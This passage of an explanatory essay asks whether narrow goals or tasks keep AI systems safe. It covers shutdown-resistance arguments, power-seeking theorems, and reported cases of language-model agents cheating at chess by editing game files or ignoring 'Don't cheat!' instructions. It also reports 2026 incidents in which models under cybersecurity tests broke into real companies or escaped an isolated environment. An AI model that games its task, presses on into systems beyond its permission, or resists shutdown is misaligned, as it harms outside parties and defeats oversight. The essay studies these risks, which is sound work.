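But the robot may have other ways of getting the same result. It could lock the door, or take a route where nobody can reach it. The neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to prevent. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective. The list of exceptions has to grow as the robot's choice of actions widens.

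LeCun also pointed out that companies can correct bad objectives, as Facebook had done several years earlier when it stopped trying to maximise clicks. Russell took this as evidence against LeCun's position, since capable people had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both points are fair. Facebook could change the objective because its system had no way to prevent the change, whereas the coffee robot is an example of a system that could prevent one.

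LeCun also proposed building a specialised machine whose only job is to stop a dangerous general one. He expected it to win if the two had similar computing power, because he thought specialists always beat generalists. That may be true in chess, where both sides have to play by the same rules, but it is less obvious in an open world, where the general system can choose the kind of contest. Bengio thought Russell might object that the defensive machine could itself have both weapons and a wrong goal.

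### Fixed objectives and uncertain ones

Russell generalizes from the example, accepting fixed objectives only where designers can specify everything that matters to people "within the machine's scope of action". In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers choose a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works on a simulated Go board but works badly for recommending medical treatment, because patients, families, doctors, hospitals and insurers have different preferences that nobody fully knows in advance.

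Much of the safety of narrow systems comes from the fact that their actions can't affect what their objectives leave out. A chess program's objective leaves out nearly everything that people care about, including their lives, but this is harmless because no chess move affects those things. If the program could take actions that did affect them, the same objective would be dangerously incomplete.

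Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but isn't certain what they are. It learns about them from what people do, including when they try to switch it off. The Future of Life Institute describes a mathematical game in which Russell and colleagues compared the two designs. A robot with a fixed objective disabled its off switch, while a robot that was uncertain about its objective had a reason to let people decide whether to switch it off.

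Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it waits, and a person allows a good plan but stops a bad one, the expected value is 6, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

The advantage of waiting depends on the person's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, the expected value of waiting falls to $6-10e$, so the robot does better by acting alone when $e$ is above 40%. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10, waiting is worse whenever there is any chance of human error. Russell acknowledges that people's actions often don't reflect their preferences. For example, a machine that saw someone blunder and lose at chess might conclude that the person wanted to lose.

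### Four combinations of goal and action space

The coffee robot and the chess program both have narrow goals, but they differ greatly in what they can do. A system with a wide goal can likewise have either a narrow or a wide range of actions.

| Goal | Action space | Example | Likely effect of a mistake in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | Chess program | Bad moves and lost games |
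| Narrow | Wide | Russell's coffee robot | Harm to whatever the goal leaves out, and resistance to shutdown |
| Wide | Narrow | Chatbot without tools | Bad advice, which does harm if someone follows it |
| Wide | Wide | Language-model agent with a computer | Harm anywhere that its permissions reach |

A narrow goal is a safeguard only when the system's actions are also narrow. In a wide action space, it can be worse than a wide goal. The coffee robot is dangerous because its objective includes only coffee, so it will sacrifice anything else for a slightly better chance of success. Francesca Rossi, another participant in the debate, argued that such a robot needs to understand that coffee isn't important enough to kill someone for. That amounts to giving it a wider goal that includes the people around it.

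Like a self-driving car, a system with a short list of actions can still do serious harm. A social media algorithm that selects posts has a narrow goal, getting clicks, and one kind of action, choosing what to show. According to Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, such algorithms learn to change people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. Its designers would probably have described the algorithm's domain as a list of posts, but its actions also affected the people who read them, and its objective gave no weight to those effects.

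### How many goals favour staying on?

The coffee robot shows that one goal can make avoiding shutdown useful. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that this is true of most goals, and later researchers have tried to prove it.

A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose that an agent can let someone shut it down, which leads to a single end state, or it can stay on and then choose any of $k$ other end states. Chance assigns a value to each state, with no state favoured over another and no ties. Each of the $k+1$ states is then equally likely to be the best, so

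$$P(\text{shutdown is best}) = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With two other end states, shutdown is best a third of the time. With 99 others, it is best only 1% of the time. Nearly everything the agent might value requires it to stay on, even though it doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows the same pattern with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die by running into a ghost, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The paper gives these three outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. Death has the highest value in two of the six orders, and one of the fruits does in the other four.

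The general theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a value. Their definition of power is the average ability to achieve many different goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

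Here $s$ is the agent's current state and $R$ is a reward function drawn from a range of possibilities. $V_R^*$ is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

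If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept that state's reward. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states, so their theorems don't require rewards to come from a particular random distribution. Whenever an arrangement makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another reachable end state gives one that favours staying on. Staying on is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that the imbalance grows with the number of alternatives, as it does in the simplified case.

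This argument does not apply to a chess program, because the program has no representation of being shut down. Its states are positions on a board, and none of them includes someone unplugging the computer. It does have instrumental goals within the game, since a queen, for example, is useful in almost any plan for winning. Pac-Man avoids the ghost for the same reason that the coffee robot disables its switch. In a narrow domain, though, a program gains power only over a chessboard or a maze.

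### Real goals are not random

One objection to these results is that nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. Thorstad compares a well-trained AI with a decent person who meets an old lady at a road crossing and could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. More of these options are crimes than kind acts, but that doesn't make a crime likely, because neither upbringing nor AI training assigns values to the options at random.

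Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful ways of gaining power. In the simplified case, suppose the designers give shutdown a value of 0.95, while k other states have random values between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best with probability $0.95^k$, which is 60% with 10 other states but only 0.6% with 100. A wide action space therefore makes an approximate preference for shutdown unreliable. If the designers can give shutdown a value above 1, it is always best, however many alternatives there are. But nobody has shown in general how to train such a strong preference into a highly capable system and be sure that it will last.

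Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. In a thought experiment called Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something trivial, such as counting sheep. If there are 99 outcomes outside Dreamland and 900 inside, and their values are assigned at random, the best outcome is in Dreamland about 90% of the time. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland and do trivial things forever.

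If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it is wrong, presumably because an agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The result also depends on what the modeller treats as a single state, which weakens any precise figure such as $1/(k+1)$. The coffee robot argument is unaffected, because it starts from a specific goal and doesn't count states.

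Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and seeking enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An AI might likewise want more computing power without being willing to harm anyone to get it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

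Tarsney partly defends the original claim, treating an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, because a destroyed agent can do nothing, while a working agent can act or choose to do nothing if that is best.

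Most real choices involve giving something up, and in those cases the theory often makes no prediction. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 25%, with the rest equally likely. Neither position gives more power in general, because the better one depends on what the agent wants. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, because the second gives it only a 92% chance of doing so. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%.

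The theory predicts more when an agent has a realistic chance of near-total control, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects it to predict much less about an agent that lives among many others of similar strength, where seeking power takes resources and is risky. Instrumental goals are therefore a greater concern for a system that can act almost anywhere than for one that can act in only a few ways. An agent can also have power without taking it from another. If a group of friends orders a pizza and each will accept any topping another suggests, each of them has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

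### Systems that don't maximise perfectly

Turner and colleagues' original theorems apply to agents that always find the best possible policy and can see the whole state of the world. No large AI system is like that. Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that perfect optimisation isn't necessary, and that it is enough for a training process to be "retargetable", which means that changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect the resulting system from one outcome to another.

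Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. An early learning method called DQN was too weak to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli then consider a stronger method that can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. If the key is worth more, the trained program may stay where it is. If someone swaps the two values, it will leave to get the sword. A program that can explore the whole game has many more reasons to leave, because most of the possible rewards are outside the first room.

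By this account, a system may seem free of instrumental goals only because it isn't yet competent enough to pursue them. Turner and Tadepalli give this as the reason the machine-learning agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown, and they expected the tendency to appear as training methods improved. They also list cases in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying, such as an AI whose goals match human interests or a system that nobody can redirect towards new outcomes.

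A further objection is that a trained system may not maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't guarantee that the finished network will pursue reward. One common reply is that any system that isn't a consistent maximiser can be tricked into guaranteed losses, so competition or further training will remove the inconsistency. Tarsney is sceptical of that reply, despite assuming in the proofs that agents are maximisers.

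Some of the results hold even for systems that don't choose the best outcome. A program that picked its final destination at random and could reach it would still usually leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, because most destinations are outside it. A program that pressed buttons at random would probably not get out. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random address and turning the steering wheel at random. The argument therefore applies only to systems that can reliably reach distant outcomes.

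### Does the argument apply to language models?

Language models may be a better case for the sceptics than the programs in these examples. Thorstad argues that serious mistakes are most likely when designers have to turn their wishes into a simple formula, such as curing cancer as quickly as possible. In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent machine with that goal gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with the same goal. It answered that it would not, because the purpose of curing cancer was to reduce suffering.

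Thorstad similarly argues that a general system's broad knowledge is a safeguard against goals that go wrong in new situations, because it helps the system to understand what people meant. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A language model, trained on text about nearly every subject, can explain why that would be a mistake.

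Russell had already answered an earlier version of this argument, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A machine may correctly predict that its plan will cause problems for people, but the prediction won't change the plan if the machine's objective gives those problems no weight. Improving a self-driving car's driving doesn't make it refuse to go to certain addresses. Thorstad could reply that this assumes the objective is fixed and separate from the machine's knowledge, whereas a language model may learn what people value and how to behave from much of the same training. The disagreement is about whether training makes a system act on human values as well as understand them.

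A conversation with GPT-4o can't settle that, because it only tests what the model writes when writing is all it can do. Arbital describes a more troublesome possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which a system already expects its plans to lead to a result that people would hate but behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky compares this with testing a possible con man by asking him for five-dollar bills before trusting him with a much larger sum. A con man waiting for the large sum would hand over the small bills, just as an honest person would. A chess program can't deceive its programmers this way because it has no model of them, but a language model's training data includes a great deal about people and how they test AI.

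None of this shows that current models are deceptive. The theorems describe idealised agents, and neither Turner's papers nor Tarsney's include measurements of a trained language model. Thorstad offers one informal conversation as evidence for the opposing view. Observed cases of AI agents leaving their assigned task are more direct evidence, because they show what a system does when it is able to act.

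## Does a narrow task keep a capable system inside the task?

Giving a system a narrow task doesn't limit what else it can do. A chess program can only play chess, but a language-model agent asked to play chess may well be able to open a web browser too, even if its instructions mention nothing but chess.

A system may stay within its domain because it lacks the ability to do anything else, because it lacks access to what it would need even if it has the ability, or because it has both but someone has instructed it not to use them. Parents can likewise keep a teenager from driving by never teaching them, by hiding the car keys, or by forbidding it, but only forbidding it relies on the teenager's cooperation.

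Designers can also rely on a limit that isn't there, and they may not find out until the system has gone past it.

### The circuit that became a radio

An early example involved a system that understood nothing. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an experiment from around the turn of the century in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one. An evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs, scores them and recombines the best, connected ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches. The computer tested each candidate by setting the switches and measuring what the real circuit did, rather than by simulating it.

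The scoring rule for any signal above 60 cycles per second was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right).$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency and $k$ is a constant. $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements taken over two milliseconds. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. Layzell added the first term because transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so without it the search would have had almost nothing to reward at the start. As a result, even amplified noise earned points. A signal at or below 60 cycles per second earned only $a$, because Layzell wanted to avoid counting the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 cycles per second, as oscillation.

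Ten of the 20 runs produced a genuine oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial.

The surroundings affected other circuits too. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because the instrument had become part of the circuit. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

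The scoring rule suited a circuit made up only of ten transistors and the switches between them, but the actual circuit also included the circuit board, the measuring instruments and any signals in the room. Layzell had foreseen and excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, but the rule didn't exclude the others. The search used no knowledge of radio, so a system doesn't need wide competence to leave its intended domain, only a connection to something outside it and a score that rewards using that connection.

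A simulation would have prevented this. Bird and Layzell point out that whoever writes a simulation has to specify every way the surroundings can affect the circuit, so a simulated circuit can't pick up a signal that nobody put in. But a simulation can also leave out effects that a circuit needs to work. When they simulated their circuits, including the stray electrical effects they expected in the hardware, the circuits failed to oscillate, because the real ones relied partly on physical details that nobody had thought to include.

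### Language models that changed the game

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI agents, gave language models a narrow task but a much wider range of actions. Each model had to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human or any of the models. Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February 2025, according to TIME. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models played Black and entered their moves through a computer's command line.

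In chess games against Stockfish, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. While losing one game, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the computer's record of the pieces' positions, which gave it a dominant position and made Stockfish resign. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after hints from the researchers, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini didn't try.

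Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the rates were approximate because companies change their models without telling users. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests than in the main study, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in between. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, o3, cheated in 88% of runs.

Stockfish could not have done what o1-preview did, because its only output is a legal move. The language models wrote text, which the computer ran as commands. If Palisade had accepted only legal moves from the models, they would have been as confined as Stockfish despite all their other abilities, provided that the program reading the moves had no exploitable faults.

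Critics of the study questioned whether the models had cheated. Programmers edit game files for ordinary reasons, such as checking how an engine behaves in a lost position. The instructions encouraged the models to look around the computer and did not mention a tournament or a test of chess skill. Since no model could beat Stockfish by playing well, a model might reasonably have taken the task for a puzzle with an unusual solution. Defenders replied that everyone knows the rules of chess, and that most of the models followed them under the same instructions.

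Later experiments give each side some support. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated a newer chess test by Dean Valentine, in which an agent could secretly get moves from a chess engine. The original instructions described the test as a measure of the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do. When they changed that sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players", cheating fell from 90% to 15% of games for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each condition had only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance.

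The wording doesn't explain everything. *CheatBench* also has its own chess and Go games, in which the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model and has a chance of winning honestly. Given the same task and the same opportunity to cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, while GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of games and Grok 4.7 in all of them. Some of the difference may come from the software that each company supplies with its model, since the cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 50% to 94% when the researchers replaced that software with a general-purpose version.

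### How well do instructions hold?

If a model goes outside its task because nobody told it not to, telling it not to should stop it. Phan and colleagues tested this by adding "Don't cheat!" to tasks in ten categories, from mathematical research to drawing. The scores below, averaged across the categories, roughly measure how often each agent tried to cheat.

| Agent | Original instructions | With "Don't cheat!" |
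|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% |

Two words nearly solved the problem for GPT-6 Astra but made only a modest difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a specific ban didn't always work. In one category, the instructions told the agents to solve arithmetic puzzles, such as factoring a large number, without computing with code, although they had a computer that could run it. Six of the nine agents cheated every time, by breaking this rule or in other ways, such as reading a planted answer file. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 10% of the time.

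In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues found the same pattern with puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. They hid the solution in a file and planted a bug in each game's code. Explicitly forbidding models to exploit such shortcuts reduced cheating in all five models tested but didn't eliminate it. Most models also cheated more as the puzzles became harder. In series of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

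A variant of Palisade's experiment helps distinguish misunderstanding from a willingness to break rules. Gerson and Aditya gave models 10 points for winning a game and took away 1 for a loss or a draw. The opponent was very strong, but a model could trade points for a hint that showed it the best move. When hints took few points, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro often bought them. As hints took more points, the models bought fewer and cheated more. A model that saw nothing wrong or risky in altering the game would have had no reason to buy a hint. The results suggest that these models treated cheating as something to avoid, but only when avoiding it took few points.

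An instruction to stay within a task can therefore make a system less likely to leave the task, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The instruction's effect depends on the model, the wording and how hard it is to succeed by permitted means, whereas a chess engine is confined to legal moves regardless of these factors.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies found the same weakness in their own safety tests, with more serious results. Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it could carry out cyberattacks. In a common exercise, the model has to find secret information on a fictional company's machine in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models taking such tests had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident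 in August.

The instructions in all four cases stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open in tests built by an outside partner. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The models ran without the filters that block misuse in Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

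Four models were involved, and each behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a real security company's database. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it concluded that it was in a simulation.
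- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported a case involving Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported one involving Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

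Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise. The task stayed narrow, but the models could reach systems far beyond those the testers had intended. Russell's coffee robot also has a narrow goal and a wide range of possible actions.

### A faulty set-up or a disposition?

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. There are good reasons for this view. The testers had asked the models to attack something and had wrongly told them that they were offline. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a target can look real without being real. The incidents also could not have happened if the testers had closed the connection.

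In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and withdrew part of that judgement. It now attributed the behaviour partly to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Much of the evidence concerns Mythos 5. The researchers showed other copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 took many actions, but only 1% of them were followed by clear recognition of such evidence. It could tell real systems from simulated ones, but it seldom did so while working on the task.

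The researchers then restarted the model from points partway through the incident and changed what it saw. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the signs. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

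A reminder to deal only with systems named in the task also worked, if it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a great deal of activity would have followed an instruction given at the start. However, the reruns may exaggerate the problem because each began in the middle of behaviour that had already gone wrong.

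These experiments support both explanations. Clear statements about the network and the permitted targets would probably have prevented much of the harm, which points to the set-up. But a careful person who saw so many signs of a real network would have stopped to check, and Mythos 5 did not. A separate incident is harder to blame on the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so no configuration error was involved.

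The differences between models also suggest that a model's disposition affects whether it stays inside the task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so it isn't clear how they would behave on a real network.

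Training may be one source of such a disposition. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through hard problems, rewarding them for correct answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training. In each pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its tasks 32% to 170% more often. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which were common in the training, than in other tasks. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it. Anthropic looked for a cause of the biased reasoning in its own training and didn't find a definite one. The behaviour didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and it had generally declined across the company's released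 models.

The incidents probably required both a faulty set-up and a disposition to press on with the assigned task. The set-up determined what the models could reach, and the disposition kept them going despite evidence that they should stop. There is no evidence that the models had a goal of escaping, which is reassuring, but this did not help the organisations they broke into. The internal research model stopped by itself, which seems to show that a better disposition can make up for a missing barrier, but it continued its attack in most reruns.

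### Which limits failed?

The designers relied on different limits in different cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which its models found their own way out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which the connection was already open.

| Case | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | What failed |
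|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | Ten transistors and their switches | Anything electrical nearby | Access: nothing shielded the circuit |
| Chess agents | Legal moves | Commands on the computer | Instruction: the models broke an unstated rule, and nothing else enforced it |
| Anthropic's tests | A simulated network | The open internet | Access: a configuration error. The instructions set no limits either |
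| OpenAI's test | An isolated environment | Another company's systems | Access: the models got past the barrier |

None of the designers could rely on a system's limited abilities to keep it within its task. The language models could do many things besides their task, and the evolutionary search needed no knowledge to find a radio signal by chance.

Anthropic's tests also appeared to limit the models by instruction, but telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't forbid it from using the internet. When that statement turned out to be false, the models had no rule to follow in its place. A list of permitted systems would have remained correct even with the connection open.

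This also matters for anyone who relies on several safeguards at once. Suppose a test's barrier fails once in 1,000 tests, and a model ignores an instruction to stay in bounds one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, they will occur together once in 10,000 tests. In Anthropic's tests they were linked, because the error that opened the connection also made the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

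Limits on access work whatever a system is trying to do. A model with no internet access can't attack a company online, even if it reasons badly or ignores its instructions. But the OpenAI incident shows that whether such a limit works can also depend on the model's abilities. A barrier that holds back a weak model may not hold back one that is good at finding flaws in software, which is the skill that cybersecurity tests measure. A chess engine needs no such barrier because it can only play chess. Developers can try to create a similar limit in a general model by using training to remove some of its abilities.

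## Can a strong system be trained to be narrow?

If developers could build an AI system that was a strong programmer, doctor or lawyer but had no other abilities, they would depend much less on instructions and barriers. But the best systems for most kinds of mental work are now general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the models best at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. Even specialised models are usually general models fine-tuned on one subject.

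Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, argued that an artificial general intelligence would use the same general machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a hand-built module for each, so its designers couldn't set the two abilities at different levels. He still thought limits could make such a system safer, since a limited task may need only limited powers. But designers would first have to understand the system's inner workings well enough to know which abilities can be separated.

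Yudkowsky was writing about a hypothetical system. Researchers have since tried to make real neural networks narrow by training them on only one task, cutting down general networks, and keeping a subject out of the training data.

### Learning a hard task from easier ones

Michaud and colleagues tested the first approach on an artificial problem about parity, whether a count is odd or even. A network is given a row of ones and zeros and must output 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. It must also learn which positions matter.

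For example, a network might be given the row 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 and have to do one of three simple tasks or a composite task that combines them. Extra digits at the start of the row, omitted here, indicate which task to do.

| Task | Positions that matter | Digits there | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 1 0 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 to 6 | 1 1 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 7 to 9 | 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
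| A, B and C together | 1 to 9 | All nine | 6 | 0 |

A network that can already do the simple tasks has a short cut to the composite one, because it only needs the parity of the three simple answers:

$$y_{ABC} = (y_A + y_B + y_C) \bmod 2 = (0 + 1 + 1) \bmod 2 = 0.$$

The real experiment used rows of 64 digits. Each of four simple tasks depended on 4 positions, and the composite task depended on all 16 of these. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. And a network that uses 15 of the 16 correct positions is right only half the time, no better than guessing, so training gives it almost no sign of progress.

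Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, each from a different random starting point. None had learned it after two billion examples. When they added the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples, even though only a fifth of the examples were of that task. This is probably because the networks computed the simple parities in their first layer of neurons and combined them in the next. Networks with one layer fewer learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

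This may help explain why general models are so good at particular jobs, since broad training can supply the easier skills that a hard one depends on. But the networks needed only the four tasks that made up the composite one, not anything as unrelated as Roman history. The experiment therefore supports training a specialist on all the skills its job depends on, which may be a much narrower range than a general model's training covers.

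Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is on real tasks. They point out that developers in many domains can train a good specialised model using only data from their domain. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a vast collection of text.

### Cutting a general model down

Even if a network has to learn many skills together, developers might be able to separate them afterwards. They could use pruning, which removes neurons that the desired skill doesn't need, or distillation, which trains a small new network to imitate a large one on the chosen task.

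Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To find out which neurons matter, Michaud and colleagues gave each one a score:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\right]\right|.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\theta_g^*$ for the same weights with neuron $g$ removed, and $L$ for the error on the wanted task. A neuron's score is the average change in error when it is removed, and pruning starts with the lowest-scoring neurons.

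They pruned small networks that had learned two composite parity tasks, trying to keep one skill and remove the other. The two skills were often entangled, so some of the unwanted skill often remained even after as much pruning as the wanted skill could survive. How much remained varied with each network's random starting point.

Further training with a penalty on the weights worked better. The network now had to minimise

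$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] + \lambda \sum_g \lVert \theta_g \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \theta_g \rVert$ is the overall size of neuron $g$'s weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the penalty treats each neuron's weights as a group, it tends to shrink whole neurons to zero. In the network that Michaud and colleagues describe in detail, this removed the unwanted skill completely and made the wanted one easier to isolate.

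They then compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. One task was recognising handwritten even digits, starting from a network that could read all ten digits. Pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer training examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Pruned networks could also be smaller, since the other methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

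The other task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and then retrained it briefly on Python. For a given size and accuracy, this took much less data than distilling a new model or training one from scratch. The comparison favours pruning in that the pruned model had already learned a great deal, but it is still fair for a developer who has a general model to start from.

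Choosing which neurons to remove made surprisingly little difference. After moderate retraining, models that had lost random neurons did about as well on Python as models that had lost the lowest-scoring ones. If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons, random pruning should have done more damage. Either its knowledge of Python is spread widely through the network, or the scoring method failed to find it.

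Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the models may have become smaller without losing many of their other skills. They also used a simple pruning method and did not tune every setting, so better techniques might separate skills more cleanly.

They leave open what general models have learned. If a model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the useful ones to a small specialist. If it comes mainly from a single general method of thinking, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes, an equally strong specialist may be hard to make.

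### Leaving a subject out of the training data

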